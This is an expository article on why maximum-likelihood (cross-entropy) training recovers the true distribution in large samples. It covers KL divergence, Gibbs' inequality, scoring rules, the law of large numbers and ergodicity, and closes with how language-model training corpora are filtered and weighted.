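# Why maximum-likelihood training recovers the true distribution in large samples, and how small samples break the guarantee

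## Likelihood, cross-entropy and the argument in outline

Maximum likelihood fits a probability model to data by choosing, from a set of candidate models, the one that makes the observed data most probable. The idea appears in eighteenth-century work on errors of observation, and its modern theory dates from the 1920s. Engineers use it to train most classifiers and to pretrain large language models, although machine-learning texts usually describe the same procedure as minimising cross-entropy.

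The main theoretical support for maximum likelihood is a guarantee about large samples, called *consistency*. If the data come from some true distribution, then under suitable conditions the candidate that the method picks approaches that distribution as data accumulate. The usual argument for consistency is short, but it needs several conditions that brief presentations tend to leave out.

### A coin that lands heads seven times in ten

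A probability model assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities sum to one. A model of a coin toss has a single parameter θ, the probability of heads. The *model class* is the set of distributions that training can choose from. Here it contains one distribution for each θ from 0 to 1.

Suppose that ten tosses give seven heads and three tails, and that no toss influences another. A candidate with heads probability θ then gives this particular sequence the probability

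$$L(\theta) = \theta^7 (1-\theta)^3 .$$

This is called the *likelihood* when viewed as a function of θ with the data fixed. It is not the probability that θ is the right value, and the likelihoods of different candidates need not sum to one.

Products of many probabilities quickly become too small to handle (any particular sequence of a thousand fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹). In practice, people take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and divide by the number of observations to get the average log-likelihood. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the candidate with the highest likelihood also has the highest average log-likelihood. Machine learning practitioners flip the sign. The *log loss* of a model on one outcome is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that outcome, so a confident correct prediction has a loss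 near zero and a confident wrong one has a large loss.

| Heads probability θ | Likelihood of the ten tosses | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.00179 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.00222 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.00048 | 0.765 |

The slope of the log-likelihood is 7/θ − 3/(1 − θ), which is zero at θ = 0.7, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is the observed share of heads. The estimate also matches the observed shares when there are more than two possible outcomes, provided the model class contains every distribution over them. Stigler (2007), in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, credits this result to Joseph Louis Lagrange, who showed in 1769 that the observed relative frequencies make a set of observations most probable. A smaller model class can give a different answer. If it contained only θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.9, the estimate from the same ten tosses would be 0.5.

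### From the sample average to cross-entropy

The *empirical distribution* p̂ gives each outcome its observed frequency in the sample. For the ten tosses, it gives heads 0.7 and tails 0.3. We write p for the true distribution that produced the data and q for a candidate model. Aboulalaâ (2026) complains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that machine-learning accounts often write all three as P. This notation does cause a good deal of confusion about what training achieves.

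Take a sample x₁, …, xₙ in which the outcome x occurs nₓ times. The average log loss has one term per observation. Equal outcomes contribute equal terms, so they can go together:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q(x_i) \;=\; -\sum_x \frac{n_x}{n}\,\ln q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x \hat p(x)\,\ln q(x).$$

The right-hand side is the *cross-entropy* between the empirical distribution p̂ and the model q, which is the average log loss of q under p̂. The equality is exact, so maximising the likelihood of a sample is equivalent to minimising this cross-entropy.

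In general, the cross-entropy of a model is its expected log loss on data from the true distribution:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\ln q(x).$$

If the model is the truth itself, the expression becomes the *entropy* H(p), the expected log loss of the true distribution on its own data. No model can have a lower expected loss, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. The difference between the two is the *KL divergence*,

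$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = H(p,q) - H(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

the extra expected loss from using the model instead of the truth. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* traces entropy to Claude Shannon in 1948 and the divergence to Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler in 1951. The order of the arguments matters, because the first one supplies the weights. For continuous quantities such as heights, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

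The same subtraction works when the empirical distribution p̂ replaces p. The entropy of p̂ depends only on the sample, so the candidate q with the lowest cross-entropy against p̂ also has the lowest KL(p̂ || q). Training therefore brings the model as close to the sample as the model class allows. The guarantee, however, is about KL(p || q), the divergence from the true distribution, which nobody can compute without knowing p.

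Suppose the coin is fair. This is compatible with the data, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. The fitted model, θ = 0.7, has an average log loss of 0.611 on the ten tosses. This is below the entropy of a fair coin, 0.693, so the model seems to have beaten the lowest expected loss any model can reach. But on future tosses its expected loss is 0.780, which is worse than guessing even odds, and its KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.087. To avoid being misled in this way, engineers measure *held-out loss*, the average log loss on data not used in training.

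### Nats, bits and perplexity

The numbers above are in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give *bits*. One bit is about 0.693 nats, which is the entropy of a fair coin.

*Information Theory and Distribution Modeling* (McAllester, 2017) explains how bits relate to data compression. For any model q, there is a code that stores each outcome x in at least log₂(1/q(x)) bits and at most one bit more, so an outcome with high probability under q gets a short code. If we treat a million tosses of the fair coin as one long outcome, the code uses at most one extra bit for the whole sequence, which is negligible. A code built for the right model takes a million bits to store the tosses, and a code built for the 0.7 coin takes about 1,126,000 on average. The difference is the KL divergence, 0.126 bits per toss.

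*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average log loss in nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k outcomes has a perplexity of k, so perplexity is the number of equally likely outcomes that would leave a model just as uncertain. A fair-coin model has a perplexity of 2, and the 0.7 model has a perplexity of 1.84 on the sample used to fit it.

### Language models

A language model fits this scheme once a whole document counts as a single outcome. The difficulty is that there are far too many possible documents to list. The model gets round it by working through the text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which Aboulalaâ puts at ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each position the network gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The chain rule of probability then yields the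 probability of the document:

$$q(w_1,\dots,w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the document. For example, the document "Tea please" has two word tokens and an end marker. If the model gives "Tea" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, "please" 0.1 after "Tea", and the end marker 0.5 after that, the document has probability 0.001. The token losses are 3.912, 2.303 and 0.693 nats. Their sum is 6.908, which is minus the logarithm of 0.001. The average is 2.303 nats per token, a perplexity of 10. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states as a lemma that, for documents of a fixed length, the negative log-likelihood is that length times the next-token loss.

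Training a network to predict the next token is maximum likelihood applied to documents, and the model class is every distribution over text that the network can produce as its parameters vary. In the simpler case of a classifier, the model gives probabilities to labels for a given input, and the training loss is the sum of the log losses of the correct labels.

Actual pretraining departs slightly from the formula. Hewitt and Deas explain in *Pretraining* that developers string documents together with separator tokens and cut the stream into blocks that fill the computer's memory, because padding short documents with blanks would waste computation. A block may start in the middle of one document and end in the middle of another. The objective is still usually the likelihood of documents.

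Developers report the result per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes how OpenAI calculates it on held-out code, by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI calls this average log-perplexity. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common yardstick for AI developers. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the post's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. These correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so the recent model is on average about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

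Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, get different scores. A tokenizer that cuts the same file into fewer pieces spreads the same total loss over fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. A low score also does not show how close the model is to the true distribution because, as McAllester observes, we can measure a language model's cross-entropy by sampling text, but we cannot measure the entropy of language. The 0.76 is an estimate of entropy plus KL divergence, and we cannot tell from it how much comes from each.

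### The argument and its premises

The argument that maximum likelihood recovers the true distribution runs as follows.

1. Training maximises the average log-likelihood of the sample over the model class.
2. For each candidate, this sample average approaches its expected value under the true distribution as the sample grows.
3. The true distribution, and no other, maximises the expected value.
4. The sample averages approach their expected values for all candidates at once, so that even the largest gap anywhere in the model class shrinks to zero.
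5. The true distribution is one of the candidates.
6. The sample is large enough for the model class in question.
7. The training procedure actually finds the maximiser.

Therefore the trained model is close to the true distribution.

The average log-likelihood of the ten tosses, plotted against θ, has a single peak at 0.7. The expected log-likelihood for a fair coin has its peak at 0.5. As the number of tosses grows, the first curve approaches the second, so its peak should move to 0.5 as well.

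That "ought to" is not yet justified, because premise 2 covers each candidate separately. In a rich model class there may always be some candidate, a different one for each sample, whose sample average is still far better than its expected value. Premise 4 rules this out. It is easy to satisfy for the coin but is the main difficulty for a class that can imitate any sample. Premise 5 would fail if the class held only coins with a heads probability of 0.6 or more, since the estimate could not fall below 0.6 however many times a fair coin was tossed.

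Premise 6 concerns finite samples, whereas the other premises together support only a claim about the limit. The error of an estimate from ten tosses, or ten trillion tokens, depends on the size of the sample relative to the flexibility of the model class. Premise 7 separates the goal of training from its outcome. One line of calculus gives the coin bias that maximizes the likelihood, but no comparable method exists for a neural network with billions of parameters.

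Textbook versions often state only the first three premises. *Information Theory for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, passes from the expected log-likelihood to the average over n samples with a single "≈" in place of premises 2, 4 and 6. McAllester's slides state premise 5, but they minimise the expected loss directly, so no sample appears. Lecture notes from MIT are fuller and say explicitly that the sample average must converge "in a uniform manner", which is premise 4. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves a large-sample theorem for language models, and warns that it describes the best model in the class, which a given training run may never reach.

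Statisticians long overlooked these premises. Stigler recounts that when Ronald Fisher set out the "Method of Maximum Likelihood" in 1922, he admitted that he was not satisfied with the rigour of any proof he could offer. Harold Hotelling's 1930 proof of consistency failed because it lacked uniformity, which premise 4 covers. Abraham Wald's 1949 proof gave explicit conditions under which the conclusion follows.

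## Gibbs' inequality: why the true distribution has the lowest expected loss

Premise 3 of the argument, Gibbs' inequality, involves no data. It concerns expected losses only, and its proof takes a few lines of algebra.

### The proof

The proof rests on one fact about the natural logarithm. For every positive number x,

$$\ln x \le x - 1, \quad\text{with equality only at } x = 1.$$

To check this, take the difference x − 1 − ln x. Its slope, 1 − 1/x, is negative below x = 1 and positive above it, so the difference is smallest at x = 1, where it is zero.

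Let S be the set of outcomes that can really happen, meaning those with p(x) > 0, and suppose for now that the model q gives each of them a positive probability. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) &= \sum_{x\in S} p(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \\
&\le \sum_{x\in S} p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) \\
&= \sum_{x\in S} q(x) \;-\; \sum_{x\in S} p(x) \\
&= \sum_{x\in S} q(x) \;-\; 1 \;\le\; 0 .
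\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of the KL divergence with the ratio inverted, which flips the sign. The second applies the fact about the logarithm to each ratio q(x)/p(x), and the third multiplies out. In the last line, the true probabilities sum to one, while the model's probabilities over S sum to at most one, because the model may assign some probability to impossible outcomes. So KL(p || q) is never negative, and the cross-entropy H(p, q) is never below the entropy H(p).

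Equality holds only if q(x)/p(x) = 1 for every outcome x in S. The model's probabilities over S then sum to one, so q assigns zero probability to every outcome outside S and is the same distribution as p.

If the model gives zero probability to an outcome that has a positive chance of occurring, the log loss on that outcome is infinite. The expected loss is then infinite too, so the inequality holds trivially. For densities, a divergence of zero means only that the two densities agree "almost everywhere" (the theorem in Breheny, 2024, *Consistency of maximum likelihood estimates*), so they may still differ on a set of points with total probability zero.

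With infinitely many outcomes, the entropy can be infinite. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives the example of a source that produces each whole number x ≥ 2 with probability proportional to 1/(x (ln x)²). Every model of this source has an infinite expected loss, including the true one, so expected loss cannot rank them. The KL divergence can still rank them because it averages the log of the ratio of the true probability to the model's. Breheny sets up the consistency proof with likelihood ratios for every model, where the average log ratio of a candidate's likelihood to the true one approaches −KL(p || q).

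For a coin whose true heads probability is 0.7, the true model has a loss of 0.357 nats on heads and 1.204 on tails, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611, the entropy. A model with heads at 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 on either outcome. A model with heads at 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on heads and 2.303 on tails, for an average of 0.765. The ten tosses gave the same three average losses because seven of them were heads. Both wrong models are off by 0.2, but the overconfident one has nearly twice the divergence, 0.154 against 0.082.

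### Why the logarithm

Without the logarithm, training would maximize the average probability that the model gave to what happened, which would not generally recover the true distribution. For the 0.7 coin, a model that gives heads probability θ would have an expected reward of 0.7θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.4θ. This is largest at θ = 1, so training would produce a model that treats heads as certain.

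A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. It is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of a forecaster who wants the highest expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, she can do no better than to report what she really believes. Gibbs' inequality is equivalent to the log loss being strictly proper.

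The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is also strictly proper. For a coin, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Its expected value for the 0.7 coin is (θ − 0.7)² + 0.21, which has a single minimum at θ = 0.7. The table compares four ways of grading models of this coin. Lower is better for the log loss and the Brier score, and higher is better for the other two.

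| Heads probability θ | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected accuracy | Expected probability of what happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 70% | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 70% | 0.66 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.70 |

Accuracy is the share of outcomes to which the model gave the highest probability. Every θ above 0.5 predicts heads, so accuracy is the same at θ = 0.51, 0.7 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper. The score in the last column is improper because its best value is at θ = 1.

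The entropy of a coin, plotted against its true heads probability p, is an arch that is zero at both ends and 0.693 in the middle. On the same axes, the expected loss of a fixed model θ is a straight line tangent to the arch at p = θ, where the model is correct. Because the arch curves everywhere, it lies below each tangent except at the point of contact. So for any true p, only the model with θ = p has an expected loss as low as the entropy.

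Leonard Savage described this construction in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version for any finite number of outcomes. Apart from some technical conditions, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly curved function in this way. The arch for the Brier score is p(1 − p). The arch for the error rate (one minus accuracy) is two straight segments that meet in a peak at p = 0.5. A tangent to a straight segment touches all of it, so a whole range of models has the same expected loss.

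Many scoring rules are strictly proper, but only the log loss depends solely on the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose two forecasts of a football match give the home side a 0.6 chance of winning, and the home side wins. One forecast splits the remaining 0.4 evenly between a draw and an away win, and the other puts all of it on a draw. Both have a log loss of 0.511. The multi-outcome Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the outcomes, so it is 0.24 for the even split and 0.32 for the other forecast.

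José Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, the logarithm is the only proper rule that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, up to rescaling and a term that does not depend on the forecast. To see why when there are finitely many outcomes, let the loss be a smooth function s of that probability, so that the expected loss is the sum of pᵢ s(qᵢ). At the best q, moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another does not change the expected loss to first order, so pᵢ s′(qᵢ) has the same value for every i. If the rule is proper, q = p is a best choice, so pᵢ s′(pᵢ) has the same value for every i, whatever p is.

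For any two numbers a and b between 0 and 1, some third number c is small enough to appear in a distribution with a and in another with b. Therefore z s′(z) has the same value at a, c and b, so it is constant and s(z) must be a multiple of ln z plus a constant. The argument needs at least three outcomes. For a coin, the probability of one side fixes the other side's, so the Brier score also depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give a different short proof that covers densities.

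Log loss is practical for language models because it requires only the probability of the document being scored, whereas the Brier score also requires the sum of the squared probabilities of every possible document. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids that sum by scoring one token at a time.

In that paper's experiments on training from scratch, the log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score gave noticeably different results, although all three are strictly proper and have the same optimum. The Brier score converged most slowly and performed worst at the end. One likely reason is that the log loss has larger gradients early in training. Another is that the experiments reused training settings from earlier work with the log loss, which may have favored it. Work on the alternatives continues, and *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with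 Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to models that generate text through continuous vectors.

Strict propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the lowest expected loss. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. In the table, the Brier score is the same for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9, while the log loss is lower for 0.5.

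### What a small divergence guarantees

No trained model reaches a divergence of exactly zero, so the inequality is of little use without some account of what a small divergence means. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is easier to interpret. Tulsiani describes it as a limit on detection: given a single draw, no test can tell the two distributions apart by a wider margin. *Pinsker's inequality* connects it to the KL divergence in nats:

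$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore means that the model's probability for any event, including one nobody has checked, is within 0.1 of the true probability. If the true probability is 0.3, the model's is between 0.2 and 0.4.

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a proof that starts with a coin whose true probability of heads is p and whose probability under the model is θ. The divergence is zero at θ = p and has slope (θ − p)/(θ(1 − θ)). Since θ(1 − θ) is never more than 1/4, the slope is at least 4|θ − p| in size, so the divergence is at least 2(p − θ)². For a general distribution, recording only whether some chosen event happened turns the distribution into a coin. This cannot raise the divergence, because the lost part is a weighted average of the divergences inside and outside the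 event, and Gibbs' inequality makes each of those at least zero. The full divergence is therefore at least twice the squared difference between the true and model probabilities of any event.

For the 0.7 coin and the 0.5 model, Pinsker's bound is 0.203 and the actual total variation distance is 0.2. Canonne shows that no smaller constant in Pinsker's inequality would work for all distributions. The inequality is much weaker for large divergences, and above 2 nats it gives no information, because total variation distance can't exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), always stays below 1, and Canonne shows that it is at most √2 times Pinsker's bound.

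Both bounds limit the absolute error, so they allow large relative errors on rare events. If an event has probability 1 in 1,000 and the model assigns it 1 in 10,000, the divergence is only 0.0014 nats.

### Omitting and inventing

Pinsker's inequality has no general reverse, because total variation does not bound KL divergence from above (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012, *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of $L_1$ balls*). A model that assigns zero probability to an event with true probability 0.001 can be within 0.001 of the true distribution in total variation and still have infinite KL divergence.

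Giving probability to impossible outcomes raises the expected loss much less than giving almost none to an outcome that does happen. The expected loss weights each outcome by its true probability, so an outcome that never happens adds nothing to the sum, however much probability the model gives it. The loss rises only because less probability remains for real outcomes. If a model gives a tenth of its probability to impossible outcomes and divides the rest in the correct proportions, its probability for every real outcome is 0.9 times the true one, and its divergence from the true distribution is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. If a model instead gives a probability of one in a million to an event whose true probability is a tenth, and is otherwise correct, its divergence is 1.056 nats, ten times as much. This divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for the event approaches zero.

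Maximum likelihood therefore favours models that cover everything in the data, even if they also give some probability to things that never occur. For a language model, this adds little to the loss. Suppose a model is perfect except that 99 of every 100 documents it generates are nonsense that nobody writes. It gives each real document a hundredth of the true probability, so its extra loss is ln 100, or 4.6 nats per document. On documents of a thousand tokens, that is less than 0.005 nats per token. The reversed divergence, KL(q || p), would be infinite for this model, but nobody can train on it directly, because computing it requires the true probability of whatever the model generates.

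### From next tokens to whole documents

A language model's training loss is a sum over tokens, while the guarantee concerns distributions over documents. The *chain rule* for the KL divergence links them. For a document of two tokens, a and b, both distributions factor into the probability of a and the probability of b given a, so the log of the ratio splits in two:

$$\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{q(a,b)} = \ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} + \ln\frac{p(b\mid a)}{q(b\mid a)} .$$

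Averaging over documents from the true distribution turns the left side into the divergence between the two distributions over documents. The first term on the right becomes the divergence for the first token. The second becomes the divergence for the second token, averaged over the first tokens that really occur. Repeating the split for a document of T tokens gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

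where w₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. Gibbs' inequality applies to every term, so the sum is zero only if the model's next-token probabilities are correct after every stretch of text that can occur.

Suppose a source writes A or B with equal probability and then repeats the same letter. A model that treats the two letters as independent, with A and B equally likely, matches the true letter frequencies at both positions. Its divergence on the first letter is zero. The first letter determines the second, but the model gives the correct second letter a probability of only 0.5, so its divergence there is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Calculating the divergence directly over pairs gives the same total, since the true distribution assigns AA and BB a probability of 1/2 each and the model assigns 1/4 to each of the four pairs. The course notes *Kullback-Leibler Divergence* state the general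 result that when a model treats the parts as independent, its total divergence is at least the sum of the divergences of the separate parts.

If the draws are independent, and the model treats them as independent, their divergences add up, so ten tosses of the 0.7 coin have ten times the divergence of one. Tulsiani combines this with Pinsker's inequality to show how much data it takes to detect a small error. Any procedure that distinguishes a fair coin from one with a heads probability of 0.51, and is right at least 90% of the time for either coin, needs at least 3,200 tosses.

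Because divergences add across tokens, guarantees are weaker for long documents than for single tokens. An average divergence of 0.02 nats per token keeps the average next-token error within 0.1, but over a thousand tokens the divergence totals 20 nats. At that level, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is almost exactly 1.

### The unknown entropy

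Comparisons between language models are possible even though nobody knows the entropy of text. For two models q₁ and q₂ of the same data,

$$H(p,q_1) - H(p,q_2) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_1) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_2),$$

because the entropy cancels. If OpenAI's figures of 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for its more recent model come from the same code cut into the same tokens, the recent model is 0.15 nats per token closer to the true distribution. How far it still has to go is a separate matter. McAllester observes that a model's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the source. Since the entropy of discrete tokens cannot be negative, the cross-entropy is also an upper bound on the divergence, so the remaining gap lies somewhere between 0 and 0.76 nats per token.

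With continuous data, the expected loss is no longer an upper bound on the divergence, because the entropy of a density can be negative. In Tulsiani's example, a number is spread evenly between 0 and ½, so its density is 2 throughout that range and its entropy is −ln 2, or about −0.693 nats. Measuring the number in units half as large would raise the entropy to zero and every model's expected loss by the same 0.693 nats, but it would not change the divergences.

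## The law of large numbers and what it assumes about the data

Gibbs' inequality compares expected losses, which nobody can observe, so training uses the average loss on a sample instead. Premise 2 links the sample average to the expected loss for each model separately.

### One fixed model

Take a model q that someone wrote down before seeing any data, and draw outcomes x₁, x₂, … independently from the true distribution p. The losses −ln q(x₁), −ln q(x₂), … are then independent random numbers with a common distribution, and their expected value is the cross-entropy H(p, q). If that value is finite, the *law of large numbers* guarantees that, with probability one,

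$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q(x_i)\;\to\; H(p,q)\quad\text{as } n\to\infty .$$

How fast the average converges depends on how much the losses vary. If their standard deviation is σ, the average of n losses has standard deviation σ/√n. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this average is close to a bell curve of that width when n is large, so about two-thirds of samples of size n give an average within σ/√n of the cross-entropy.

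For the 0.7 coin and the model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, the losses on heads and tails differ by 2.197 nats, so the standard deviation of the loss on one toss is 2.197 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 1.0 nat. The average loss therefore typically differs from the expected loss of 0.765 by about 0.1 nats after 100 tosses and 0.01 after 10,000, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as much data.

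Ranking two models on the same tosses can take less data than measuring either model's loss. Per toss, the 0.9 model's loss exceeds the true model's by 0.154 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62. In 100 tosses, the 0.9 model has the lower loss only if 82 or more land heads, which happens in about one in 200 samples.

Rare, very large losses make the average converge much more slowly. Suppose an event occurs once in 1,000 draws on average and a model gives it a probability of one in a billion. The loss is 20.7 nats when the event occurs and practically zero otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.0207 nats. In about 90% of samples of 100 draws, the event never occurs, and the model's average loss is practically zero, lower than the true distribution's 0.001. If the event occurs once in 100 draws, the model's average loss is 0.207, ten times the expected value. It takes about 100,000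 draws to bring the typical error of the average down to a tenth of the expected loss.

If the model gave the event zero probability, the average would stay finite until the event first occurred and be infinite from then on. Language models avoid this because, as Aboulalaâ describes, the network produces an unrestricted score for each token, and an exponential formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero.

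### Draws that depend on one another

The words of a text are not independent draws. Evert (2009), in *Why the British National Corpus isn't a random sample*, points out that linguists usually count words or sentences but sample whole texts or long excerpts. Likelihood over documents avoids this problem if the documents are independent, because each document is then one outcome. But the relevant sample size becomes the number of documents, which is far smaller than the number of tokens. Pretraining also splits articles into blocks, and blocks from the same article depend on each other, as Aboulalaâ notes.

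Dependence between records often makes the average noisier without changing its limit. If a clerk writes down every toss ten times, 10,000 records contain only 1,000 tosses. The average loss of the 0.9 model still converges to 0.765, but its typical error is 0.03 instead of 0.01.

Stationarity and ergodicity together can take the place of independence. A process is *stationary* if the probability of any pattern is the same everywhere in the sequence. A stationary process is *ergodic* if it does not split into separate regimes that a sequence can never leave. The *ergodic theorem* extends the law of large numbers to such processes. The average of any fixed function along one long sequence converges to its expected value, provided that value is finite.

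*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow et al., 2025) uses a process that never produces two 1s in a row. In a simple version, the symbol after a 0 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the symbol after a 1 is always 0. Neighbouring symbols are strongly dependent, yet the share of 1s approaches one third as the sequence gets longer.

The *Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem* gives the long-run loss of the true distribution on a stationary ergodic process with finitely many symbols. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Compressing stationary ergodic sources* states it,

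$$-\frac1n \ln p(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\to\; H ,$$

where H is the *entropy rate*, the limit of the entropy of n symbols divided by n. In the example, the symbol after a 0 carries 0.693 nats of uncertainty and the symbol after a 1 carries none. Two thirds of the symbols are 0s, so the entropy rate is 0.462 nats.

The ergodic theorem alone does not prove that the average loss converges, because the loss on each symbol depends on the whole past, so the function being averaged changes at every step. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, this is why Shannon's original argument was for Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. *The Entropy Ergodic Theorem* credits Brockway McMillan and Leo Breiman with extending the result to all stationary ergodic sources. *A Sandwich Proof of the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman Theorem* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) bounds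 the loss between two quantities that the ergodic theorem does cover. The upper one is the loss of an approximation that uses only the last k symbols, and the lower one is the loss of a predictor that also knows the infinite past before the sequence began. The gap between them closes as k grows.

For premise 2, Algoet and Cover prove a more useful generalisation in the same paper. They consider the ratio of a sequence's true probability to its probability under a stationary model with a fixed, finite memory. The logarithm of this ratio, divided by the sequence's length, converges to the model's KL divergence per symbol, even if that divergence is infinite. Independence is therefore not essential to the rest of the argument either. In 1965, Roussas's *Extension to Markov processes of a result by A. Wald* extended Wald's consistency proof to Markov processes under conditions close to Wald's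 own.

### A coin picked once

Without ergodicity, the sample average may not converge to the expected value, even with unlimited data. Suppose someone picks one of two coins with equal probability, a fair one or one with a heads probability of 0.9, and tosses it forever. The process is stationary, and before the pick, every toss has a heads probability of 0.7. But the share of heads converges to 0.5 or 0.9, not 0.7.

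If one of two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads with probability 0.9, is picked at random with equal probability and tossed repeatedly, a model that gives heads probability 0.7 on every toss has an expected loss of 0.611. But its average loss along the sequence settles at 0.780 if the coin is fair and at 0.441 if it is biased. A richer model class does not help, even if it contains every mixture of the two coins, including the true one with equal weights. After a long run from the fair coin, the likelihood is highest for the mixture that puts all its weight on that coin. The run identifies which coin was picked, but not the probability of picking it.

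Suppose a coin is picked with equal probability from two coins, which land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.9, and is then tossed repeatedly. A single sequence of tosses, however long, shows the behavior of only one coin. If the training data instead contains many sequences, with a new coin picked for each, the sequences are independent draws and the law of large numbers applies to them. A model that learns the distribution of these sequences predicts heads with probability 0.7 on the first toss and then updates its prediction based on the earlier tosses. After ten heads in a row, for example, it gives heads a probability of 0.899.

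Riechers and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on toss sequences from a bag of N coins with evenly spaced biases. When a trained network was given tosses of a fair coin, its loss rose at first, because the first few tosses suggested a bias, and then fell as the evidence accumulated. For many coins, their theory predicts an average excess loss of about 1/(2ℓ) nats after ℓ tosses, which is 0.01 after 50 tosses, and the measured losses followed the predicted curve. They describe scraped web text as a non-ergodic source of the same kind, since one book is about Mr Dursley and another about Mr Wonka. Even a long book gives almost no information about how often people write about either character.

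### What a corpus is a sample of

All of these results assume that a true distribution exists. Aboulalaâ defines the true distribution of text as the probability distribution of a passage drawn at random from everything people have produced in a language, so a high-probability passage is typical but not necessarily correct. Developers do not draw their training text this way.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in detail how the model's training corpus was built. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents from crawls up to the end of 2024. Filtering for spam, adult content, length and language left 38.8 billion, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Classifiers sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. To choose the topic weights, the developers trained many small models on different mixtures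 and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on a set of benchmark tasks. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of science and software. They then discarded low-graded pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The finished corpus also contains about three times as many tokens of code as the pool they came from.

Other recipes weight the same web differently. *K2-V2* (2025) treats copies as an indirect sign of quality and gives a document with more than 1,000 copies a weight of 10. A page with 2,000 copies is 2,000 times as probable as a unique page in the raw crawl, but only ten times as probable in the K2-V2 corpus. After the Olmo deduplication, the two are equally probable until the quality weights are applied. DataComp-LM, a curation project that Hewitt and Deas describe, removes nearly 99% of documents. Its last filter selects for pages that resemble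 Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" answers and synthetic chatbot conversations. Maximum-likelihood training on any of these corpora approaches the distribution of the process that built the corpus, including its filters and weights, rather than that of the English language or the world the documents describe.

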